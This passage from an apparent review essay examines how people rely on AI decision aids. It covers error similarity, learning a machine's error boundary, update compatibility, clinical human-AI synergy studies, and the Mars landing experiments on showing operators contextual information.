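Participants rated the human-like aids as more useful, predictable and accurate than the unlike aids, although the two kinds were equally accurate. When a human-like aid disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for an unlike aid. But the unlike aids disagreed with them more often (on 57% of questions, against 26%), so participants changed more answers overall with the unlike aids (15% against 11%). Participants' accuracy also rose slightly more with the unlike aids, though this result was exploratory and only just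 statistically significant.

Aids whose errors differed from the person's could correct more of the person's mistakes, because an aid cannot correct a mistake it also makes. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an aid answers 80 correctly.

| | Human-like aid | Unlike aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right, person wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Aid wrong, person right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
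| Person's score after settling every disagreement correctly | 80 | 100 |
| Person's score after settling every disagreement wrongly | 70 | 50 |

The person makes 30 mistakes, and the human-like aid makes 20 of the same ones, so it can correct only the other 10. The aid that errs differently could correct all 30, but it could also lead the person to abandon 20 right answers.

How much a person gains depends on which advice they accept. The regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report implies that participants accepted about 47% of correct opposing advice from human-like aids and 36% from unlike ones. For wrong opposing advice, the rates were 34% and 12%. At these rates, the person in the example would score about 75 with the human-like aid and 78 with the unlike aid. The unlike aid helps more but leaves the person much further below the best possible score. The researchers found the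 same pattern in their data.

The regression by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggests that people are better at telling good advice from bad when the aid is unlike them, although the researchers conclude that they have no evidence that the degree of similarity helps. Participants were about three times as likely to accept an unlike aid's opposing advice when it was right as when it was wrong, but only 1.4 times as likely with a human-like aid. This makes sense, because an unlike aid makes its mistakes on questions most people can answer confidently without it.

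The participants also had some reason to give more weight to an objection from a human-like aid. Suppose a person and an aid disagree on a share *D* of yes-or-no questions, and the aid's accuracy exceeds the person's by *g*. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the aid is right in ½ + *g*/(2*D*) of the disagreements. Averaged over the tasks and versions, the aids were right about 75% of the time and unaided people about 63%, so *g* was roughly 0.12. Because the human-like aids disagreed with people less often, they would have been right in about 73% of disagreements, compared with about 61% for the unlike aids. Both figures are above 50%, so somebody who could not tell sound objections from unsound ones would have done best to accept them all from either aid, and the participants therefore trusted both kinds too little.

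Aids that err only on the easiest or only on the hardest questions are artificial, and the participants were not judges or other professionals. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that current AI systems also fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

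### When people see a machine fail

A single visible mistake can reduce people's trust in a machine more than its overall record warrants. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

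The exception was students who had been told why the aid might err. They trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

An explanation for errors can help an operator if it tells her where to expect them. Suppose an aid is right on 78 of 80 ordinary slides but on only 10 of 20 slides with heavy shadows, because it mistakes shadows for soldiers. An operator who knows this can examine the shadowed slides herself and accept the aid's answer on the rest. If she hears only that lighting conditions sometimes confuse the aid, she may forgive its errors without getting better at spotting them. Her average trust goes up in both cases, so a researcher testing whether the explanation helped would have to check that her trust fell on the shadowed slides and rose on the others.

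Machines may also face a stricter standard than people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that a system can make mistakes that a person might make but must avoid those that people would find absurd. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that their own results may arise because absurd mistakes seem more severe than ordinary ones and make the aid seem less like a person, but they tested neither explanation.

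Kahneman's standard is a sensible guide to whether people will accept a system, but a poor guide to whether the system is safe. A radiologist will notice if a program mistakes a hospital bed for a fractured hip, but she is much less likely to notice if it misses a faint fracture that she has also missed, and the patient then goes home with a broken hip.

### Learning where a machine fails

An operator can safely use a machine that makes strange errors if she knows when to expect them. A machine's error boundary separates the conditions in which it is right from those in which it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats this boundary as a function *f*(*x*) that is true if the machine's answer to case *x* is right and false if it is wrong. The operator's mental model of the boundary is another function, *m*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the features of the case that she can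 see. She accepts a wrong answer when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects a right one when *m* is false and *f* is true.

To study how people learn a boundary, the researchers hired workers online to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI system named Marvin recommended whether to label each object as defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but paid nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. At these rates, accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

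Most workers improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker whose Marvin failed on every small circle. After an expensive mistake, she learned to override its advice on small red circles but still accepted it on small blue ones. She later learned to override it on the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one. She did not act as if she understood that colour was irrelevant until after about 45 rounds.

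Workers learned simple boundaries more easily. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to consider.

Randomness made learning harder still. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern but was always right about the others. The share of workers who made the best choice still rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half and barely rose.

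The pay may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents each time. With 15% errors, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and a worker who correctly accepted would still lose 16 cents about one time in seven. These workers therefore had much less to gain from finding the pattern, which was also harder to find. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to exclude careless ones. This probably removed some slow learners too, so ordinary users may find error boundaries harder to learn than these results suggest.

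A machine's errors can follow a simple rule and still look random to an operator who can't see the features that define it. Suppose a ship's collision-warning aid misses only boats with wooden hulls. At night the officer sees only lamps, so the aid seems to miss some small boats and detect others for no reason. Bansal and colleagues list this mismatch between machine and operator as one of three reasons errors can seem random. The other two are that the machine has learned a deliberately simplified rule and that the outcome itself is partly unpredictable. Telling the officer about wooden hulls would not help much at night, but showing her the strength of each radar echo might.

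### When an update undoes the learning

Operators need time to learn a system's error boundary, and a software update can make that knowledge out of date. An update's backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

Suppose the old version of a program is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new version is right on 90, but these include only 72 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. An experienced operator has learned to accept the program's advice in the 80 cases the old version got right and to solve the other 20 herself, which she always does correctly. She got all 100 cases right with the old version, but with the new one she accepts eight wrong answers and gets 92 right.

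| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own accuracy | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Cases she solves herself | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Final decisions that are right | 100 | 92 | 100 |

The program has improved on 18 of the 20 difficult cases, but she doesn't benefit while she still solves them herself. With a compatibility of *C*, her score is 80*C* + 20, regardless of the new version's overall accuracy. A colleague who accepts all of the program's advice goes from 80 to 90. The update therefore harms the operator who knew exactly when the old version erred, while helping the one who had learned nothing about it.

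She could eventually do better than before, because a program that is right on 90 of 100 cases leaves her only 10 to solve. Whether this makes up for the early mistakes depends on how serious they are, and some mistakes in medicine can't be made up for. At the rates in the Marvin game, she would earn $3.20 per 100 cases with the old version, $1.60 with the new version if she kept her old habits, and $3.60 after relearning the boundary. For every 100 cases she handled with old habits, she would need another 400 after relearning to make up the loss.

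*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment on the Marvin platform in which workers first used a version of Marvin that was right 80% of the time and then received a more accurate one. Updates improved the joint performance of worker and machine when they introduced no new errors, but worsened it when they did introduce new errors, even though Marvin itself had become more accurate.

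Developers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train them. Ordinary training minimises a measure of error *L* over all cases. Developers can instead minimise *L* + λ*K*, where *K* measures errors on the cases that the old version got right and λ sets the weight of those errors. Raising λ preserves more of what operators have learned but may reduce overall accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* simulates this trade-off for three high-stakes uses. For choosing between finished models, Bansal and colleagues similarly recommend sometimes accepting slightly lower accuracy in exchange for errors that people can predict.

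High compatibility is not always desirable. A pneumonia model repaired to rate asthma patients as high-risk would get many of them "wrong" according to the old hospital records, which would lower its compatibility score. The measure also counts every case equally and doesn't account for whether operators had learned the old boundary. If nobody had, as with the workers whose Marvin erred on both sides of the pattern, a new boundary would disrupt little.

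When developers break compatibility for good reason, they need to tell operators which familiar cases have become unreliable. An announcement that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90% would make the experienced operator in the example more inclined to accept the eight new errors.

### When mismatch lowers trust, and when it should

Mismatch lowers trust only if people notice it. The students at Cameron University saw the aid's errors, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such sign that the computer's classification was wrong, so the mismatch did not lower their trust. An update can also leave trust unchanged, because the operator in the example has no reason to be suspicious until the first of the eight new errors is discovered.

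A close match between human and machine errors can also keep trust too high. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were nearly three times as likely to accept wrong opposing advice from a human-like aid as from one unlike humans. They had come to expect the human-like aid to be accurate, and it made its errors on hard questions, where they had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

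Trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time, whereas trust in all-human teams usually grows. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, attributes the decline to people overestimating the systems at the start. If that is the cause, at least part of the decline is a correction. An operator who expects an aid to be right 95% of the time and finds it right 80% of the time ought to trust it less. Her trust has fallen too far only if she ends up treating the aid as though it were right less often than that, say 60% of the time. Researchers who measure only trust cannot tell whether it has fallen too far.

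Expectations about machines affect trust even when behaviour is the same. Schmutz and colleagues describe interviews by Musick and others with people who had worked in laboratory teams. Those who believed that they had an AI teammate, though all their teammates were human, said that its presence made it harder to develop a shared mental model. Expectations can also increase trust where machines have a strong reputation. In a chess study that the review cites, people trusted suggestions from an AI system more than those from humans, probably because they knew that computers play better.

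Low trust can be hard to reverse. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation suggesting that operators commonly respond to a disagreement with the machine by neglecting it and relying on their own judgement. They then lose its advice in the cases where it is better than they are, and the chance to learn which cases those are. An operator who has stopped consulting the aid will also be slow to discover that a later version is much improved.

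Matthews and colleagues also propose that people interpret a disagreement with a machine differently depending on whether they see it as a tool or a teammate. Someone who sees a tool will treat the disagreement as a technical problem and look at the data or the method. Someone who sees a teammate may feel unsupported, or think the machine is overstepping its role, and may need a conversation to resolve the matter. The researchers call this theory preliminary because there is still little evidence about such humanlike conflicts. The theory suggests a practical danger, which is that an operator who feels slighted by a warning may reject it for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

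Designers should therefore aim to calibrate trust rather than simply raise it. Matthews and colleagues say that calibration should be the priority, and they point out that the trust people report can differ from how much they use a system. It is better to measure behaviour, specifically how often operators accept advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.

### How much a person and a machine should share

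If people prefer advisers that make the same kinds of errors they do, but can learn more from advisers that make different ones, designers have to decide how alike a person and a machine should be. The British ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues have argued since 2006 that team members need compatible but not necessarily identical awareness. They describe awareness as spread across a whole system of people and equipment, where each member sees the situation in a way that suits its role and passes particular facts to others when the work requires it.

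If a ship's officer recognises a pilot boat and a warning aid registers only a target, their pictures of the situation are compatible, because both can be true and each leads to a correct expectation about where the boat will be. On USS Vincennes, the crew believed the aircraft was diving, but the radar data contradicted this, so no division of roles could have made the belief and the data compatible.

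Stanton's position is closer to Endsley's than it may appear, because she also limits shared awareness to the facts that teammates' tasks have in common. But Stanton also holds that two people with different roles will understand even a common fact differently. The weakness of this idea is that investigators can easily call two people's pictures of a situation compatible after a success and incompatible after an accident. A researcher could avoid this by asking each team member, during the task, to predict what the others will do.

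Some evidence supports the emphasis on compatibility. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied decisions in a three-member hierarchy of people and AI and found that mutually incompatible mental models caused dissonance between agents and degraded their joint activity. This is a reason to avoid contradictory expectations, but it does not mean that a person and a machine should make the same judgements about each case.

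The clinical tally by Campagner and colleagues shows how clinicians and a machine can gain from judging differently. The researchers define synergy as final decisions that are more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the machine's. They prove that, if clinicians keep any answer on which they and the machine agree, synergy requires two conditions. Clinicians must be right more often than wrong when they overrule the machine, and the machine must be right more often than wrong when clinicians switch to its answer. This is because the final decisions differ from the machine's only where clinicians overruled it, and from the clinicians' first answers only where they switched.

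Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. The table shows accuracy at each stage and how often clinicians accepted advice that contradicted their first answer, calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Correct opposing advice accepted | Wrong opposing advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
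| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 81% | 10% |

In the four studies without synergy, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but these clinicians had hardly stopped correcting it. They rejected at least 85% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but also between 59% and 84% of the correct advice. In the knee study they overruled the machine 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases, so they would have been more accurate if they had trusted it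 more.

Campagner and colleagues also recommend making the errors of people and machines as unrelated as possible. This creates more opportunities for one to correct the other, but does not ensure that the corrections happen. In the knee study, clinicians and machine were both wrong at first in 5.4% of cases, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors were unrelated, and there was no synergy. For colorectal lesions, they were both wrong in 13% of cases, about twice the 6% expected from unrelated errors, but the final decisions were better than either's alone. The colorectal study differed in how clinicians settled disagreements. They were right 79% of the time when they overruled the machine, and when the machine was right and they were initially wrong, they usually switched to its answer.

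The seven studies differed in too many ways to show why some clinicians were better at judging the advice. Five used simulated AI systems. Clinicians accepted correct advice most often in the two that used real systems, on colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, but that could be a coincidence, and only seven orthopaedists took part in the X-ray study. Campagner and colleagues suggest training people on examples of a machine's errors, having them answer before they see its advice, and withholding the advice when it is likely to be wrong.

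A person and a machine therefore need a common way to identify the object under discussion, as the reused track number on Vincennes showed, and the person needs to know the machine's error boundary. They are better off using different evidence and making different mistakes, for the same reason that a Patriot crew needed evidence the computer had not used. But a difference helps only if the person can learn it. A ship's officer can work well with an aid that misses only small boats, because she can watch for those herself. She may do worse with an aid that misses fewer vessels overall but in no pattern she can see.

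## The Mars landing experiments: showing operators the facts the machine used

A ship's officer who cannot see hulls at night will not discover that her warning aid misses only wooden boats. Designers could show her the facts that the aid's performance depends on. Divya Srivastava, Karen Feigh and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried something similar in online experiments about landing a probe on Mars. Some participants saw the facts behind the machine's advice before they saw the advice, and others did not. The researchers call these facts contextual information, or context.

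Three of the researchers had co-written the review by Andrews and colleagues, which noted that a quantitative link between shared mental models and the performance of human-AI teams was missing. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh) describes their first experiment, in which the machine's advice was always right. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) adds a second phase in which the advice was right 60% of the time.

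### The task

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars and had to approve or abort a plan to land a probe. A program called the AI Mission Computer gave a second opinion. Its answers followed a script, so the researchers controlled when it was right. A participant who received context went through each trial as follows.

1. She looked at three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
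2. She judged whether these conditions were risky or safe enough for a landing, then saw the computer's answer to the same question, which was always correct.
3. She looked at six charts of the proposed landing, covering its speed, heating rate, total heat, acceleration, path over the ground and the confidence of reaching the site. Shading marked safe, risky and dangerous values.
4. She chose to land or abort.
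5. She saw whether the computer would land or abort.
6. She made the final decision.

Participants without context started at step 3. They saw what the plan would do to the probe but not the conditions behind the plan. They were in roughly the same position as someone using a system whose inputs are hidden.

Each phase had 90 participants, who each completed ten trials. A third had no context, a third viewed the three screens, and the rest viewed the screens and answered a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half the people at each level of context had to mark every chart as good, bad or "maybe", while the others only looked at the charts. In a talk with the same title as the first paper, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) showed examples of the screens. Two satellites counted as bad coverage, three as acceptable and five as great, and the weather had four levels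 of risk.

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants didn't need to know anything about spaceflight. They watched training videos and had to reach a minimum score in six practice rounds. They were told whether their decisions were correct in the practice rounds, but not in the ten trials that counted.

### When the advice was always right

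In phase one, before seeing the computer's advice, participants without context made the same choice as the computer in 60% to 85% of trials, while those with context did so in 80% to 95%. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0001). Because the computer was always right, these figures also measure accuracy. Context therefore helped people judge the plan for themselves.

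The difference disappeared once participants had seen the advice. Final agreement averaged about 90% with or without context, because people without it changed more of their answers. We can roughly estimate how many they changed by taking the middle of each range and assuming that nobody switched away from the computer's answer. By this estimate, participants without context started at 72.5% agreement and switched to the computer's answer in nearly two-thirds of their disagreements, while those with context started at 87.5% and switched in a fifth.

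Some participants understood the plan and others copied the answer, but their final scores were the same. An employer who recorded only final decisions would therefore have concluded that the extra screens were a waste of time. In its conclusion, the first paper reports no significant improvement in the team's final performance. According to the abstract, performance improved, but this is true only of the judgements people made before they saw the advice.

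The first paper also describes the switching as over-reliance. That term is wrong when the advice is always right, and Srivastava and colleagues later accepted that the tendency to agree "may be seen as positive behavior" in this phase. The practice rounds may have given participants grounds to trust the computer, so they did not necessarily make correct decisions for the wrong reasons. But somebody who relies on the computer in this way has little else to base a decision on when it fails.

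It is harder to say whether context made people more resistant to advice, because the researchers describe their measure of switching in two ways. In one place it is the share of disagreements that participants resolved, and in another it is the share of all trials in which they changed their answer. People with context initially disagreed with the computer less often, so if the second description is right, they would have switched less even if they deferred just as readily when they disagreed.

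### When the advice failed in certain weather

In phase two the computer gave wrong advice in four trials out of ten, always under particular weather conditions that participants did not know about. The researchers wanted to imitate an algorithm that works well on data like its training data but fails in unfamiliar conditions. They set the computer's reliability at 60% because earlier research suggested that automation starts to harm people's performance below about 70%.

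Context had no significant effect on overall agreement, either before the advice (p = 0.21) or after it (p = 0.08). But when the researchers separated the trials by whether the advice was right, final agreement rose towards 100% with context for right advice and fell towards 40% for wrong advice. The effect on wrong advice was significant (p = 0.0006), though there were only 120 such decisions at each level of context, four from each of 30 people.

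The two changes partly cancelled out, so this didn't show in the overall figure. Total agreement would be a poor measure even without this cancellation, as an example with three imaginary participants shows.

| Participant | Right advice accepted (of 6) | Wrong advice accepted (of 4) | Total agreement (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
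| Accepts only right advice | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Accepts mostly wrong advice | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as the ideal when the machine is right 60% of the time. The best and worst participants in the table both agree with the machine that often, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, avoids this problem by defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

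Some of the improvement may have come from the computer's risk rating rather than from the context itself. Participants who saw the weather also saw whether the computer rated conditions as risky, and that rating was always correct. If the computer rated conditions as risky but then recommended a landing, participants could have noticed the contradiction without understanding the weather. Testing a fourth group that saw the three screens but not the rating would show how much the facts helped on their own.

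Another possibility is that participants became more cautious. The computer's errors were "all risky", which presumably means that it recommended landings it should have rejected. A picture of a dust storm might make people more inclined to abort any landing, so they would reject more of the bad advice without judging the plans any better. But participants also agreed more often with correct advice, which counts against this explanation, because caution alone would have led them to reject good landings too. However, the researchers report no separate significance test for that increase.

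Even with the weather in front of them, participants still accepted about 40% of the wrong advice.

### What deference costs when conditions change

The harm this does depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose an adviser is always wrong in storms and always right otherwise. An operator who accepts all its advice is right only in calm cases, so her accuracy equals the share of calm cases. A more careful operator catches 60% of the errors, about the share that participants with context caught, and never rejects good advice. A third operator also catches 60% of the errors but wrongly rejects a tenth of the good advice.

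| How the operator treats advice | Accuracy with storms in 5% of cases | Accuracy with storms in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 60% of errors and rejects no good advice | 98% | 84% |
| Catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of good advice | 88.5% | 78% |

An operator who accepts everything the adviser says does only three percentage points worse than the careful operator in a calm season, but 24 points worse in a stormy one. The weather accounts for the change, since the adviser is equally good in both seasons and the operator behaves the same way. Phase one was the extreme case, in which the adviser never failed and deferring to it did no harm.

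The bottom row shows why an organisation might encourage the wrong habit. A manager comparing operators during the calm season would find that the one who accepted everything was right 95% of the time and the sceptic only 88.5%. The manager might then tell the sceptic to trust the system more, which would be correct advice only until the storm season.

If a share *s* of cases are stormy and an operator catches a share *c* of the errors but rejects a share *r* of good advice, she is right in (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sc* of cases. She does better than someone who accepts everything if *r* is less than *cs*/(1 − *s*). With *c* at 60%, the limit on *r* is about 3% when storms are rare and 40% when they are common. An operator who cannot see the weather does not know which limit applies. If she can see it, she can accept advice freely in calm conditions and examine it closely in storms, which keeps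 *r* low and *c* high.

The formula weights all mistakes equally. If losing a probe is ten times as bad as cancelling a good landing, and all the good advice is to land, an operator in the calm season could reject up to about 32% of the good advice and still do better than one who accepts everything. So when a machine's rare errors are disastrous, operators may be right to be more sceptical than the accuracy figures alone would justify.

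When failures are rare, people also have little chance to learn that the machine can fail. If storms occurred in 5% of cases, about 60% of participants in a ten-trial experiment would never encounter one and would have the same experience as the people in phase one.

### Context compared with explanations

Designers more often try to make advice easier to judge by attaching an explanation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compares explanations with task context, using data from 180 people and an adviser that was again right 60% of the time. One group had context, one had explanations, one had both and one had neither.

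The explanation was a single sentence shown with the computer's advice. In one example, participants read that the heating looked risky and that the acceleration and landing charts looked particularly bad. The sentence always supported the advice, even when the advice was wrong. In those cases, it cited two or three charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice.

Participants given context, explanations or both made the correct final decision in about 80% of trials, compared with about 70% for those given neither. The difference was significant for all three groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The 80% is consistent with the figures on wrong advice. The computer was wrong in 40 of every 100 trials, so a participant who accepted 40% of its wrong advice would be right in 24 of those 40. To be right in 80 trials overall, she would have to accept the computer's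 advice in 56 of the other 60, or about 93%.

People who had only explanations changed their answers to match the computer's slightly more often than people who had context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context is better at reducing over-reliance. But the difference may reflect the timing of the two aids rather than over-reliance. Participants saw the context before giving their first answer, so it could improve that answer. They saw the explanation afterwards, so it could help mainly by getting them to change it.

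Suppose, with invented figures, that a group given context starts with 78 right answers in 100, makes four good switches and two bad ones, and finishes with 80. A group given explanations starts with 70, makes 12 good switches and two bad ones, and also finishes with 80. The second group switches more than twice as often, but wrong advice misleads both groups equally often. Agreement with wrong advice is therefore a better measure of over-reliance than the number of switches. The measured rate of such agreement fell towards 40% with either method.

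The statistics for switching are also weaker than the paper indicates. It reports p < 0.0001 next to an F statistic of 3.469 with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom. F compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group, and a value of 3.469 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but much less impressive. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it could be significant merely because people with no help switched more than everybody else. (A similar slip in the phase one results pairs an F of 0.933 with a p-value of 0.8565, which fits 0.033.)

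Two of the four groups came from the earlier experiments. The researchers recruited new participants for the explanation groups, so they could not assign people at random across all four conditions. The people who signed up later may have differed in skill or motivation. The standard for passing the practice rounds may also have differed. According to the 2022 talk, participants in phase one had to get two of the last three practice scenarios right, along with most of the questions about context. The comparison paper gives a threshold of five practice trials out of six. If the reused groups had faced the easier standard, the explanation groups would have started with an advantage.

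The experimental setup favored both methods. The weather screen showed the condition that caused the computer to fail, and the explanations named charts that participants could check at a glance on the same display. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people check an explanation when doing so takes much less effort than the task itself, and otherwise tend to skip it. An explanation that refers to a patient's whole medical history might therefore help much less than one that refers to the heating chart.

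*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting advice and found that text explanations kept people's reliance steady, while displaying the machine's confidence improved it. People also got better at telling right advice from wrong when the system asked them questions. In the Mars comparison, making participants mark each chart had a significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.014), although the paper's text lists only context and explanations as significant. The effect was probably beneficial, because the phase two results had suggested a benefit.

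### Whether agreement shows shared awareness

Srivastava and colleagues describe their results as improvements in shared situation awareness. They measured this by checking whether the participant and the computer gave the same answer before the advice appeared, a measure they call crude. The two would be scored as sharing awareness perfectly even if one chose to abort because of the heating and the other because of a storm.

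The measure of shared awareness also changes its meaning between the phases. When the adviser is always right, participants who understand the situation better will agree with it more. When it is wrong in storms, they will agree with it less, and the researchers count a drop towards 60% as better calibration. The measure therefore tracks accuracy rather than shared awareness.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify the increase in awareness directly, because they had no way to measure it in people who neither saw the context nor marked the charts. They infer it from performance, reasoning that high-performing human teams have shared mental models, so better performance here points to greater shared awareness. But performance can improve for other reasons, such as spending longer on the problem or being asked for an extra judgement. The argument also assumes that shared models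 and performance are linked, so it cannot provide the missing evidence for that link.

Participants with context were better placed at the level of perception. That part of the claim needs no measurement, because somebody who has not seen the weather screen cannot know about the dust storm. It is less certain how participants interpreted what they saw. The researchers could have tested this with Endsley's SAGAT, by pausing some trials to ask everybody whether the storm would reach the landing site and what it would do to the probe.

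### Whether participants learned when to trust the computer

The abstract of the two-phase study's journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, goes further and states that participants could identify the limits of the computer's abilities. In other words, they had found the computer's error boundary, as the workers who learned Marvin's habits had found his.

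A participant could have rejected the bad advice without knowing anything about the computer. Suppose two participants see a severe storm over the landing site and decide to abort, but the computer then recommends landing. One keeps her answer because of the storm, and the other keeps his because he has worked out that the computer fails in storms. Both reject the advice, so the agreement figures cannot distinguish them. Asking participants to predict, from the weather alone, whether the computer's next recommendation would be right could show the difference.

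This distinction matters when the evidence is less clear. If the charts look good and the storm looks minor, a participant who knows the computer's weakness will still be suspicious, while one who relies on her own reading of the storm will be vulnerable to the computer's error. But participants had little opportunity to learn about the weakness. Marvin's users lost money after each mistake, whereas the Mars participants received no feedback during the ten trials. They could discover an error only by disagreeing with the computer and being confident that they were right.

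The claims about trust have less support. According to the 2023 abstract, context "accurately calibrated" operators' trust, and the journal abstract also mentions calibrating trust. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire after the last trial, on a scale from −3 to 3. In phase two, participants' ratings of their trust in the computer's capabilities fell slightly as context increased, but the effect of context was not significant (p = 0.48). In the comparison with explanations, ratings were close to 1 in every group.

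A single trust rating at the end could not have shown calibration, because it averages a person's trust in calm weather and in storms. Participants' decisions are better evidence. Those with context accepted less of the wrong advice, regardless of their answers on the questionnaire.

Participants who had context reported more effort in both phases and significantly more mental demand in phase two. Srivastava and colleagues write that context raised people's confidence in their own performance in both phases, but their figures for phase two show no significant effect.

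### From volunteers to operators

The participants were novices who worked with the computer for ten trials, and the researchers designed its errors so that novices could detect them. Experts might need the context less because they would ask for it themselves, but they can also overlook facts that a system lacks. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), three to six of the eight professional pilots in each group that used a system with no traffic data chose an airport without considering its traffic, compared with one of eight working without AI support.

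Participants in the Mars experiments were under no official time pressure. Srivastava and Feigh report that those with no context or explanations took roughly three seconds per trial. If that figure is right, they could hardly have read six charts, and some of the benefit of context may have come from slowing people down. Context made the task take longer, and marking the charts added much more time. A Patriot crew with about a minute to decide would not have time to work through three screens and a quiz first. It would need the relevant facts on display before the alarm, so that it already understood the situation when the machine's advice arrived.

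All participants also gave their own answer before they saw the computer's. Many real systems show the recommendation first, and an operator who hasn't yet chosen an answer may defer more readily than these volunteers did. The experiments are therefore better evidence about adding context when operators already make an independent judgement than about adding it to an ordinary warning display.

Designers can use this method without examining the model's internals, so a hospital or an airline could display the inputs to a commercial system even if the manufacturer kept the algorithm secret. Srivastava and Feigh add that the benefits held in another of their experiments, which varied how abstractly the screens presented the facts. But the Mars computer had three kinds of input, and the researchers knew that weather was the important one because they had designed the failures themselves. A designer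 whose system uses thousands of inputs has to choose which to show, often without knowing where the system fails. Irrelevant facts would add to the operator's workload, and the screen could still omit the one that matters.

Showing operators the machine's inputs does not reveal errors in them. If a faulty sensor had reported clear skies during a storm, the computer would have used the false report, the participant would have believed it, and the extra screen would have made the mistake look better supported. Operators also can't learn from the inputs about facts the machine never had, such as the intensive care missing from the pneumonia data.

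## Displays for drone operators and airline pilots: showing plans, reasons and forecasts

Participants in the Mars experiments saw the facts that the computer had used. Designers can also show an operator what a machine is planning, why it chose that plan and what it expects to happen. Researchers call this transparency. Much of the research has a military purpose, because armed forces want one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles. Airline pilots have a related problem when an emergency forces them to land somewhere other than their destination and they have to compare several airports quickly.

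### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, bases a model of such displays on Endsley's three levels of awareness. The first level of the display shows the machine's current state, goal and plan. The second shows its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account. The third shows its forecast, with the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these estimates.

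For example, a fishing boat is sinking in fog, and a planning program recommends a route for a drone that will drop a life raft.

| Level | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal and plan | Goal: drop a raft beside the fishing boat. Plan: send drone 2 along the coast. Drone 2 is airborne and carrying a raft. |
| 2. Reasons | The direct route is four minutes shorter but crosses an active firing range. Drone 1 is nearer, but its camera cannot see through fog. |
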